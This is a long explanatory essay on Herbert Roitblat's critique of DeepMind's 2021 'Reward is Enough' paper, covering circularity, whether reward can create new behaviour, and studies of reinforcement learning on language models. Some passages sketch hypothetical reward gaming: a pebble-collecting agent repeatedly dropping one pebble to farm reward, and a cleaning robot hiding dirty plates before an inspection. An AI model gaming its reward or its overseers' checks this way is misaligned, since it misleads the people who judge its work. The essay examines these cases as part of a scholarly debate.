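# Herbert Roitblat's critique of "Reward is Enough"

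## The 2021 paper and Roitblat's replies to it

*Reward is enough*, a theoretical paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of the AI company DeepMind, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in May 2021 (volume 299, article 103535). It proposed that the simple aim of collecting as much reward as possible in a rich environment could account for perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that people call intelligence. Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, replied within weeks that this aim could not account for them. In his view, people do the hard part of the work before any reward arrives, by turning a problem into a form that a machine can handle.

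The two sides also define general intelligence differently. "Reward is Enough" defines it as the ability to achieve varied goals flexibly in different contexts. Roitblat defines it as the ability to solve many types of problem, and he counts formulating the problem as part of solving it. If Silver and colleagues are right, the route to a general AI is already clear in outline, which is to build a better reward learner and put it in a complex environment. On Roitblat's view, that learner would still solve only the problems that people have prepared for it, and a general AI would also need the missing ability to formulate problems itself.

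### Reinforcement learning and the squirrel

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward over time. Silver and colleagues describe it as an interaction between two systems, an agent that makes decisions and an environment that comprises everything else. The environment includes the agent's own body, if it has one, along with the body's sensors and moving parts. In one of their examples, the agent is a squirrel's brain, and the environment includes the squirrel's eyes and paws as well as the trees, the snow and other squirrels.

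Time runs in steps. At step t the agent has a history Hₜ, the whole sequence of what it has observed (O) and done (A) so far:

Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ

The agent uses that history to pick an action, Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where α stands for the agent, whatever its internal design. The environment returns the next observation, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ε stands for the environment and ηₜ for a source of randomness, such as a gust of wind. The agent has limited memory and has to act in real time, so a lion keeps approaching while the agent decides whether to run.

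One of the observations is the reward, Rₜ, a single number (a "scalar") that arrives at every step and measures progress towards a goal. For the squirrel, it could be satiation, or negative hunger. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, which may be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less.

A made-up case shows why the total matters. Suppose a squirrel gets a reward of 1 for eating an acorn today, or 3 for burying it and digging it up in 100 days, when food is scarce. With a discount of 1 per cent a day, the buried acorn is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ today, or about 1.1, so the squirrel should bury it. With a discount of 2 per cent, it is worth about 0.4, so the squirrel should eat it now. Where burying is better, a squirrel that forgets the spot gets nothing, and one that lets a neighbour watch it dig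 probably gets nothing either. So to avoid hunger, a squirrel needs planning, memory, some skill at deceiving neighbours, and the eyesight to tell good nuts from bad ones. The DeepMind argument is that maximising reward is enough to produce such abilities, without anyone naming them as goals.

### Two claims, and what the authors leave out

The paper's main claim, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that we can understand intelligence and its abilities "as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". The rival approach gives each ability its own objective, such as parsing for language or recognising objects for perception. Silver and colleagues think that a single objective explains more, because it accounts for why an ability exists. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten. A single objective also explains how the abilities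 come to work together in one creature, which is a problem for anyone who builds them separately.

"Reward is Enough" grants that a designer can get any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence. Its hypothesis is broader. It holds that an agent pursuing one of many possible rewards in a complex world will develop the abilities associated with intelligence without being rewarded for each one. An agent that earns +1 for every round pebble might end up studying the tides, persuading people to help, and founding a pebble-collecting corporation. On this account, the abilities depend much more on the richness of the environment than on the choice of reward. The paper also separates its hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can express every goal. Someone could accept the older hypothesis and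 still doubt that pursuing any one goal produces intelligence.

Silver and colleagues' second claim, which can be called the "learning conjecture", is that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will in practice become intelligent, and that this would be "a complete pathway" to artificial general intelligence. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that it developed new openings, a sense of the whole board and a habit of playing safe when ahead. They also cite agents that learned Atari games and a robotic system that learned to grip objects. They admit that all of these environments are far narrower than an animal's.

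The claims are separate, since reward could explain why squirrels are clever even if no computer ever became clever by trial and error in a usable amount of time. Sutton made much the same distinction that October, when the psychologist Stephen José Hanson asked him why the paper had so little about how an agent builds models of its world. "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution," he replied in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021).

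The disclaimers in the paper fit that reply. Silver and colleagues write that it "does not delve into the nature of the agent". They give no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs before it behaves well. They write that how fast and how far the abilities develop will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its assumptions, and they accept that learning can fail in artificially constructed environments. They leave the question of how to maximise reward in practice to the rest of the field. These are large omissions, but Silver and colleagues acknowledge them, so a critic who complains only that the paper has no recipe is repeating what it already says. Arguing that no recipe of this kind can work would dispute the learning conjecture.

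### Roitblat's statements, March to July 2021

Roitblat had made much of his case before the paper came out, in his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*. He reviews the main branches of AI and argues that the programs in each work because their designers have already structured and simplified the problem. In symbolic AI, people write the rules. In machine learning, the designer turns the problem into three sets of numbers, which represent the inputs, the outputs and the model. Roitblat rejects the common description of deep neural networks as learning their own representations, because the structure of the network determines which representations it can reach. He concludes that general intelligences would need "the capability to define and structure their own problems".

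Those quotations and summaries come from *Why AI can't solve unknown problems*, a review that the technology site TechTalks published on 29 March 2021, eight weeks before the DeepMind paper went online. Roitblat added by email that learning is finding a path through a space of parameter values, and that nobody yet has a method for generating the representations and goals that define the space. He also called the language models of the day "plagiarists with a layer of abstraction".

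Roitblat's first comments on the paper itself appeared on 7 June 2021 in Ben Dickson's TechTalks article *DeepMind scientists*. He allowed that trial and error "might be enough" given unlimited time, but said that otherwise it faces the old problem of infinitely many monkeys at typewriters. He also said that reinforcement learning starts from a finite set of actions, a reward signal and a value function (an estimate of the reward still to come). He argued that supplying these is precisely the problem of general intelligence.

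A month later, on 7 July, he published an essay of his own, TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, with a blunter verdict: the DeepMind proposal was "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He placed it third in a line of attempts to explain all learning by one generic mechanism, after B. F. Skinner's behaviourism and a 1986 neural network that learned English past tenses. He makes three objections:

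- The argument is circular, because the authors define intelligence as achieving goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximising of reward.
- Reward only selects among actions that already exist, so something else has to create them.
- People supply the representation of every problem that these systems solve, whereas a general intelligence would have to formulate its own.

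Roitblat's complaint about representation applies the thesis of his book to a new target. The charge of circularity is mostly new in July, though in June he had already called reinforcement learning relevant but "not very explanatory". If the circularity charge is correct, it damages the reward-is-enough hypothesis, whereas the points about selection and representation bear mainly on the learning conjecture. Roitblat does not separate the hypothesis from the conjecture, which makes the TechTalks essay harder to answer or agree with than it needed to be.

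His position on time also seems to have moved. In June, unlimited trial and error might have sufficed. In July he wrote that reinforcement learning, "as a selective process, cannot do it", with no mention of how long it gets. The July position is the more interesting of the two, since Silver and colleagues had already declined to promise anything about speed. (A small slip: the essay opens by quoting the paper on "attributes of intelligence", where the published sentence has "abilities that are studied in natural and artificial intelligence". Roitblat gives the published wording further down, and his argument does not turn on it.)

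### Other readers

Some of the people Dickson asked were hostile, but Patricia Churchland, a neuroscientist and philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, told him, "I may be wrong, but I tend to see this as a milestone." Her one reservation in the TechTalks article was that an account in terms of personal gain seems to miss social behaviour, such as mammals and birds putting themselves in great danger for their young. She thought a small change would fix this, letting the agent maximise reward for "me-and-mine", and she did not consider her reservation a major criticism.

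At the end of the year, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) published a longer rebuttal, *Scalar reward is not enough*. They list Roitblat's essay among the earlier criticisms, but their own objection is to representing reward as a single number. They do not object to maximising reward, and they accept the hypothesis as it stands for knowledge, learning and imitation. But animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and adding these up with fixed weights can rule out sensible compromises.

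For example, a squirrel might have three ways to spend the winter, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for food and safety. Whatever weights one chooses, so long as they add up to 1, one of the lopsided winters scores at least 5 and the balanced one scores exactly 4. A squirrel that maximises the weighted sum will therefore never pick the balanced winter, even if it is the only one a squirrel would survive. A different formula, such as scoring each winter by its lower number, would solve this particular case. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that some preferences, such as a strict ranking in which safety always comes before food, cannot be represented by a single number at all. They also worry about AI safety, and compare the pebble collector to the well-known thought experiment of an AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

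Their remedy is to give the agent a list of rewards, one for each objective. This sort of worry did not move Sutton, who called a single-number reward his "null hypothesis" in the AIhub interview and said he would hold on to it as long as he could. The list would not satisfy Roitblat either, because somebody still has to write it.

### Silver and Sutton since 2021

Two of the paper's four authors returned to the subject in April 2025 with *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI trained on human writing is running out of useful data, and that agents should now learn mainly from their own experience of the world. They want "grounded" rewards, signals from the environment such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or a carbon dioxide reading. The usual alternative is for a human expert to judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, which they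 think limits what an agent can discover.

The old hypothesis remains, in a more cautious form. "There is an argument", they write, that a single grounded reward may be enough for broadly capable intelligence if an agent optimises it very effectively. A footnote restates the hypothesis as saying that intelligence "can emerge naturally from the maximisation of reward". In 2021 the claim was that one could *understand* intelligence in terms of reward, and the idea of agents actually becoming intelligent appeared mostly in the conjecture. The footnote merges these two ideas, much as Roitblat had done.

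Silver and Sutton also make an admission that Roitblat might have welcomed. They write that the reinforcement learning agents of the AlphaZero years "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality, from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones with many rewards that seem ill-defined. They propose to bridge this gap by letting the user shape the reward. If a person asks for help with fitness, for example, a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into one number, and the person's satisfaction would be used to correct the formula over time. The reward is still a single number, but a person now helps choose what it measures. The essay cites neither Roitblat nor Vamplew and colleagues.

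Silver and Sutton have both since left their employers to pursue the idea. Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton announced in July 2026 that he was leaving the startup Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They aim to build an agent that never stops learning from its own experience. Sutton estimates that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

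However, Sutton has become harsher about the available methods. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". Fifteen months earlier, he and Silver had written that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. *Reward is Enough* (2021) is compatible with either opinion, since it allowed that a good agent might need undiscovered algorithms.

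## Whether the argument is circular

Roitblat's charge of circularity rests on a three-line summary of the DeepMind paper. In his TechTalks essay, he supports each line with a quotation:

1. Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, because it drives "most if not all abilities" that researchers study in living things and machines.
2. Intelligence is "a flexible ability to achieve goals".
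3. Success is measured by reward: "success, as measured by maximising reward".

Roitblat writes that, taken together, these lines define intelligence as the ability to maximise reward, and then use the maximising of reward to explain where intelligence comes from. He compares this to a joke in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a would-be doctor is asked why opium makes people sleep and answers that it has a sleep-inducing power. That answer only names the thing that needed explaining. Roitblat also gives the example that accumulating a lot of money is enough to be wealthy, where being wealthy means having accumulated a lot of money, which doesn't explain how to become wealthy.

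The objection would be fatal if Roitblat's summary were accurate, but his third quotation stops just before the verb. Silver and colleagues wrote that success, "as measured by maximising reward, demands a variety of abilities associated with intelligence". Roitblat is right that the first half of this sentence is roughly a definition of success, but he omits the second half, which is a claim about the world. Silver and colleagues go further in the next sentence, writing that in such environments any behaviour that maximises reward "must necessarily exhibit those abilities".

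A smaller problem is that the first line of the summary quotes a claim about a list of abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, while Roitblat's own wording concerns intelligence in general. A zoologist can find out whether an animal can tell crocodiles from logs without knowing anything about its rewards. So "Reward is Enough" links abilities to rewards, which people can check separately, and the link might not hold. A similar claim about money is that anyone who wants to accumulate as much as possible in a modern economy will need arithmetic, some law and a talent for negotiation. That might be false, since some people inherit their wealth.

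### A shortcut on the pebble beach

The claim fails if a narrow trick earns the most reward. "Reward is Enough" describes a pebble collector that gets +1 for each round pebble and is supposed to end up running a corporation. If dropping a pebble and picking it up again counts, the agent can earn 8,640 a day with one pebble and one skill, at one pick-up every ten seconds. Suppose the alternative is to spend ten years building a pebble corporation, earning nothing in the meantime, and then to collect a million a day.

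Whether the trick or the corporation is better depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. As a plain sum over thirty years, the trick brings in about 95 million pebbles and the corporation 7.3 billion, so the agent should choose the corporation. With a discount of 1 per cent a day, the trick is worth about 864,000 pebbles at the outset and the corporation about a hundred-millionth of one pebble, so the agent should choose the trick. Silver and colleagues allow either way of adding up, and they suggest that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. But in this made-up case, changing the discount rate is enough to prevent it, even though the tides and the people stay the same.

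A decent defence is that the claim concerns the behaviour that earns the *most* reward, and in a complicated world a simple trick can usually be improved on. Even the pebble-dropper would do better if it kept thieves away, repaired its arm and eventually designed a faster one, and each improvement requires another ability. But the agents in the paper have limited memory and time, so the relevant behaviour is the best they can manage within those limits, which could well be the simple trick.

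Glukhov (2022), who works on AI at JPMorgan Chase, makes a similar objection in *Reward is not enough*, using another of the paper's examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues say the robot will need language to predict mess from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage children to make less of it. "No, it must not," Glukhov answers, because it could also destroy the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. This is a poor example of a robot without abilities, since killing a whole family before anyone switches it off would take a fair amount of planning. A better example would be a robot that pushes the dirty plates into a cupboard before an inspection, since a footnote in the paper suggests that a person might judge the cleanliness by inspecting occasionally.

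### What makes an environment rich

Glukhov has a better example from biology. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one reward that may have driven natural intelligence, but he points out that plants make up most of the Earth's biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Biomass is only a rough measure of reproductive success. Still, his point is hard to dismiss, because the natural world is the richest environment anyone knows of and most of what thrives in it doesn't plan, talk or bluff.

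"Reward is Enough" defines the environment to include the body, so it could answer that the moss and the squirrel on the same tree have different environments, and that an organism without eyes or legs has a much simpler one. That answer seems reasonable, but it risks circularity. If the moss's environment counts as simple *because* moss gets by without intelligence, then "rich" just means "the kind of environment in which intelligence develops". The claim that reward produces intelligence in rich environments can then never be false, and Roitblat's complaint is right.

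So Silver and colleagues need a way to tell that an environment is rich before anyone sees what develops in it, and they do not quite have one. Their introduction describes natural environments as "so complex that they require sophisticated abilities in order to succeed", which measures complexity by the abilities required. They list eleven ways in which environments differ, such as whether other agents are present and whether the agent can observe everything, but they set no threshold for counting an environment as rich.

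The most promising criterion is about memory. "Reward is Enough" says that in a rich environment, the knowledge an agent might need far exceeds its capacity, so the agent cannot start with all of it and has to learn. Someone could measure that in advance, but an environment can meet this criterion without requiring language or social skill. For example, an agent might face a different hundred of a casino's billion slot machines each day. It cannot store the odds of every machine, so it has to learn, but the best policy is only a rule for trying out machines and settling on a good one.

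The problem is worst for general intelligence. Silver and colleagues argue that if an agent's experience is "sufficiently rich", a single goal such as battery life may require it to achieve a wide variety of subgoals, and reward should therefore be enough. But in that passage they explain "sufficiently rich" only as rich enough to require varied subgoals. Sutton came close to conceding this part of the charge in his AIhub conversation with Hanson, when he said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

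The evidence does not establish the claim. The kitchen robot is a thought experiment, in which "Reward is Enough" says that the robot "must presumably" have various abilities and, one sentence later, that its behaviour "must therefore" yield them. The evidence from computers is limited to AlphaZero and a few other systems in narrow worlds. According to slides based on Silver and colleagues, for a course that Precup co-taught at McGill University, the whole paper is "a thought experiment", and most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough". The natural world is the only environment that the slides confidently describe as rich enough, and everybody already knew that it contained intelligent animals. A proper test would first fix a measure of richness and predict which abilities should appear, then train the agent and check whether they do.

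### Finding the reward afterwards

Roitblat has a related complaint that does not depend on the cut quotation: once people have seen a behaviour, they can always think of a reward that would account for it. Cotton (2023), in *Reward is Enough for Collective Artificial Intelligence*, credits him with raising the possible circularity. Cotton remarks in passing that it is mathematically obvious that every function in numpy, a standard library of numerical software, could be rewritten as the optimisation of a reward. He does not think "Reward is Enough" means anything so trivial, and "Reward is Enough" does say that its hypothesis is much stronger. Still, being able to describe an ability in terms of reward is very weak support for that hypothesis.

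The complaint goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's attack on B. F. Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, which tried to explain language with concepts from animal experiments. One of Skinner's examples is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". In Roitblat's retelling, Skinner has to assume that the viewer was once rewarded for saying "Dutch" when some feature of the painting was present. The original passage, in Chomsky's *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), is about stimuli rather than rewards. Skinner held that subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the viewer could equally have said "Hideous", or "Remember our camping trip last summer?", and Skinner would have to attribute each remark to a different property of the same painting. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky objects, so nobody can use the painting to predict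 the remark.

Chomsky's argument about reward comes a little later and suits Roitblat's purpose better. Skinner defines a reinforcing stimulus by its power to strengthen behaviour, so his basic law, that behaviour grows stronger when a reinforcing stimulus follows it, is true by definition. Chomsky concludes that calling reinforcement *sufficient*, or "enough", for learning is vacuous, although calling it necessary might have some content.

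However, the parallel fails for artificial agents. A programmer sets the reward before training starts, such as +1 for a win at Go, then sees whether the program improves, so nobody infers the reward from the behaviour. With animals and people, researchers do make that inference. Silver and colleagues suggest that a squirrel might be maximising satiation, survival time or reproductive success, or minimising pain, but they do not explain how to find out which.

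Hanson put this difficulty to Sutton. People write, sing and dance, he said, and everyone now carries a telephone, but the rewards for all this "seem non-existent". Part of Sutton's answer is good. An agent with a value function can learn that things are going well before it gets a reward. In chess the reward is zero until the end, but if a program's estimate of the final result rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when its opponent blunders, the program can learn from that jump of 0.4, called the temporal-difference error. Sutton thinks dopamine signals the same quantity in the brain, for instance when a scientist wins a grant. So the lack of a visible reward does not prove that reward plays no part.

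The rest of his answer is weaker. "We don't know what our rewards are," he said, adding that they probably include intrinsic motivation, such as the value people place on understanding the world. Chomsky had already discussed this kind of reply in 1959. In one experiment, rats explored a maze without any reward and then made markedly fewer errors once food appeared, so they seemed to have learned the maze without being rewarded. In another, monkeys kept up their performance when the only reward was looking out of a window for 30 seconds. Some defenders of reinforcement responded to the rat experiment by proposing a drive to explore, but one can always propose another drive. A programmer can at least build curiosity into an agent and test its effect, but in people such a drive is often a guess.

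Roitblat adds a parallel from evolutionary biology. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised the assumption that every feature of an organism must have an adaptive explanation. Their best-known example is the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where two arches meet. Artists decorated these spaces, but the architect did not choose arches to make room for decoration. Gould and Lewontin also discussed a theory that the Aztecs practised human sacrifice because they were short of meat. According to Roitblat, other protein was readily available, and only certain privileged people, who already had enough food, ate the victims, and they ate only certain parts, whereas a society desperate for meat would have wasted less of it.

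Some human abilities may be spandrels too. Silver and colleagues encourage readers to consider how imagination, creativity and emotions "may subserve" the maximisation of reward. A resourceful reader can always find a way, even if reward had nothing to do with it. But this is mainly a problem for explaining how existing creatures came by their abilities. It is less of a problem for a prediction about future agents, because a by-product can be as reliable as the thing it comes with, just as putting a dome on four arches always produces spandrels.

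### Skinner's ghost

Silver and colleagues reply briefly to the comparison with behaviourism, writing that reinforcement learning differs "in allowing an agent to construct and use internal state". Internal state means anything the agent keeps from its past, such as a squirrel's memory of where it buried its nuts. Glukhov, who cites Roitblat's essay, thinks they have the history wrong. He quotes Skinner's later work to show that even radical behaviourists accepted inner states and only denied them a leading role in explanation. He argues that stimuli and responses correspond to states and actions, and calls the DeepMind proposal a "reincarnation of radical behaviourism".

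Sutton's defence was more relaxed. He told Hanson that "there was a big fight and behaviourism lost", and admitted that he had not studied the controversy carefully. As he understood it, behaviourists did not allow talk about what happens inside the mind, whereas AI "is all about what's inside".

Glukhov's comparison fits the reward-is-enough hypothesis fairly well but fits Sutton's daily work rather badly. Researchers in reinforcement learning do study the internal structure of their agents, far more than Skinner studied that of his pigeons. But Chomsky's complaint was that predicting a complex organism, "or machine", should require knowledge of its internal structure as well as its surroundings, and that Skinner treated the speaker's own contribution as trivial. He never accused Skinner of denying that organisms have internal structure. The hypothesis also leaves out the agent's internal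 structure, though deliberately.

It is also debatable how much a resemblance to Skinner should count against a theory. One reader commented under Roitblat's essay that at least half of the psychological world never accepted Chomsky's verdict, but gave no source. Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017), in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, write nearly the opposite: since Chomsky's attack, psychologists have generally avoided explaining children's language by reward. They think this is a mistake, and cite an experiment in which mothers spent ten minutes responding to their eight-month-old babies by smiling and moving closer. One group of mothers responded when the baby made a sound, and the other responded regardless of the sounds. Babies in the first group produced more vocalisations and better ones. Sturdy and Nicoladis concede that Skinner overstated his case,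 and they do not claim that reward explains all of language. The experiment shows an effect on babbling, which does not establish that reward can explain grammar, still less that reward is enough.

Stephen Downes replied to Roitblat's essay in more general terms. He wrote that he had seen numerous arguments of this form, and that neural networks had always eventually performed the tasks that critics called conceptually impossible. His point is a fair caution against predicting that neural networks will fail, but it does not answer the charge of circularity, because a circular argument can have a true conclusion.

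None of the four DeepMind authors seems to have replied to Roitblat directly. The closest to a reply is Sutton's conversation with Hanson three months after the essay, though neither of them mentions Roitblat. Sutton argued there that an agent needs a model of its world to get reward, so specifying the reward is enough to "drive the creation of the model", whereas Roitblat thinks reward cannot create anything.

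## Whether reward can produce anything new

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that have led to reward. An agent can be rewarded only for an action it has performed, so the action must already be one it can perform. Roitblat concludes in his TechTalks essay that rewards "select among available alternatives but they cannot create those alternatives". He writes that genes supply the alternatives in animals and that the program's designers supply them in AI.

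Roitblat gives the example of a mouse thrown into a cave. The mouse would benefit from flying and navigating by sonar, but it never learns to do either. Evolution might produce these abilities over millions of years as mutations accumulated, though even then Roitblat sees no guarantee that the mouse's descendants would end up like bats. The example is well chosen, since "Reward is Enough" lists echolocation in bats among the abilities that may arise from maximising reward.

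Bats evolved from animals that could not fly. This took both mutation and selection, because each round of selection changed the animals in which the next mutations occurred. Reinforcement learning's counterpart to mutation is exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries actions other than the one that currently looks best. So Roitblat leaves out exploration when he calls reinforcement learning "a purely selective process". He could fairly reply that exploration is not reward, and that the DeepMind paper's title mentions only reward.

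His premise that the agent has a finite set of actions is also too narrow. "Reward is Enough" allows continuous actions, such as setting a joint to any angle. Suppose a robot arm throws acorns and its reward is the distance they travel. At first it picks angles at random around 10 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so it has almost no chance of trying the best angle, which is about 45 degrees. But throws at 12 degrees go further than throws at 10, so the learning algorithm gradually raises the average angle until it reaches 45. If 45 degrees was "available" all along because the joint could bend that far, then so was everything else the arm can physically do, and the objection is much weaker.

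### Typing at random

A few basic actions can also combine into sequences that no designer listed. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar offers 27 actions, and typing "reward is not enough" takes 20 keystrokes. If Roitblat's "actions" are keystrokes, he is right that reward doesn't create any, but writing a novel doesn't create any either. If he means whole phrases, the keyboard's designer did not supply them in any useful sense.

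Roitblat's remark about monkeys typing for ever concerns how long random attempts would take. A 27-character alphabet allows 27²⁰ strings of 20 characters, so a random attempt has a chance of about 1 in 4 × 10²⁸ of producing a particular 20-character phrase. A machine making a billion attempts a second would need more than a trillion years on average.

If the typist gets a reward for each correct letter and moves on only when the current letter is right, each letter takes an average of 27 random keystrokes, so the phrase takes 20 × 27 = 540. A typist that remembers which keys it has already tried needs an average of 14 per letter, or 280 for the phrase.

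Reward leads the typist to the phrase, but whoever set up the reward had to know the phrase already to confirm, for example, that the seventh character is a space. The typist is only copying out that person's answer. The example partly supports Roitblat, because the intelligence went into the reward, but some rewards give gradual guidance without containing the answer. The person who measures the acorn's flight needs a tape measure and does not need to know that 45 degrees is the best angle.

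Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can also produce its own intermediate signals. One source is its value function, as in Sutton's chess example. The agent can also learn to predict its next observations, which gives it something to learn from at every step, and then use those predictions to plan.

This reply works well for Go because one side wins every game when a program plays against itself, so even two hopeless players produce wins and losses to learn from. It helps much less with a typist who is rewarded only for the complete phrase. Until the first success, every string has earned nothing, so the value function provides no way to distinguish a promising string from a bad one. Predicting that the A key will print an A doesn't help much either. The paper's disclaimer on sample efficiency covers this case, but it doesn't provide a way to produce the phrase.

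### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Language models provide the closest thing to an experimental test. A pretrained model is trained to predict large amounts of mostly human-made text. It writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed list. Reinforcement learning adds no tokens to that list, but it might still teach the model to write solutions that it would almost never have written before. Silver and colleagues expected something like this in 2021, when they wrote that interaction lets an agent find "new behaviours that are very different from" those in a fixed set of data.

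Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a pass@1 of 1 per cent on a problem has a pass@256 of 92 per cent.

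In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and also tested it on 821 similar problems it had not trained on. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
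| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model was about four times as likely as the original to solve a training problem at the first attempt, but it solved slightly fewer of the problems when given 256 attempts at each. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the original Qwen model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a block of about fifty programming problems, another original model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the original had not solved.

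Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics. Of the 25 problems the original model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one valid solution. They also found that a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its own pre-training version at every k. New methods seem to have come from the stronger model, which is roughly what Roitblat would predict.

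However, the results support him less than they seem to. The original model counted as "already" able to solve a problem if it succeeded at least once in some hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would succeed given astronomically many attempts, so the limit they found is a practical one. They also do not extend their conclusion to all reinforcement learning. Programs for Go and Atari games often start from scratch and can keep improving without an explicit upper bound. Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets a language model explore a huge space of possible sentences, but also confines it to sentences much like those it would have written anyway.

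### Longer training and rarer actions

Liu and colleagues disagreed in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning can make some problems solvable that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). But when *BroRL* (2025) continued the ProRL training for another 535 steps, the mathematics score stayed at about 62 and the score on a set of reasoning puzzles fell slightly, from a peak of 62.1 to 61.5. When the model instead explored more, making 512 attempts at each problem rather than 16, it passed the final ProRL scores in mathematics, programming and puzzles in less computing time.

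Part of the disagreement comes from counting only the total number of solvable problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during reinforcement learning, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. A total like the one in Yue and colleagues' table can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems.

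Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after training, and the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *Ring-Zero* trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* found the reverse of Yue and colleagues' pattern on one category of tasks for models that use tools. The trained model scored slightly lower than the original with one attempt (33.5 per cent against 36.3) but about 4 points higher with 64.

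A much smaller experiment gives a clearer picture. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest four times in five. In a few games, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best move is to try the hammer, and the researchers controlled how often players in the training games did so.

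When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs of reinforcement learning with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs did. Training even made the hammer rarer, because the key still usually worked and kept earning rewards. This is a small-scale example of what Roitblat argues. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. Whether a run learned it depended on how many groups of attempts would include a success with the hammer, and with about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance.

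One run is especially strong evidence against Roitblat's view. During reinforcement learning, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine kinds of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned from the other obstacles to try the other tool when the usual one fails. So reward can strengthen an action that has never occurred, if the agent has succeeded with similar ones. The models were tiny and the world was artificial, but a single case is enough to refute the claim that this cannot happen.

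It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine its skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part mathematical problems learned through reinforcement to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it did not improve, even though it had each separate skill. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more encouraging results in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 36 from 3, 5 and 7 as (5 + 7) × 3. Their models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as expressions with new structures.

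### Insight problems

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) predicts more specifically that AI cannot discover solutions to insight problems. A solver cannot work through these problems step by step, because every attempt fails until the solver sees the problem in a different way.

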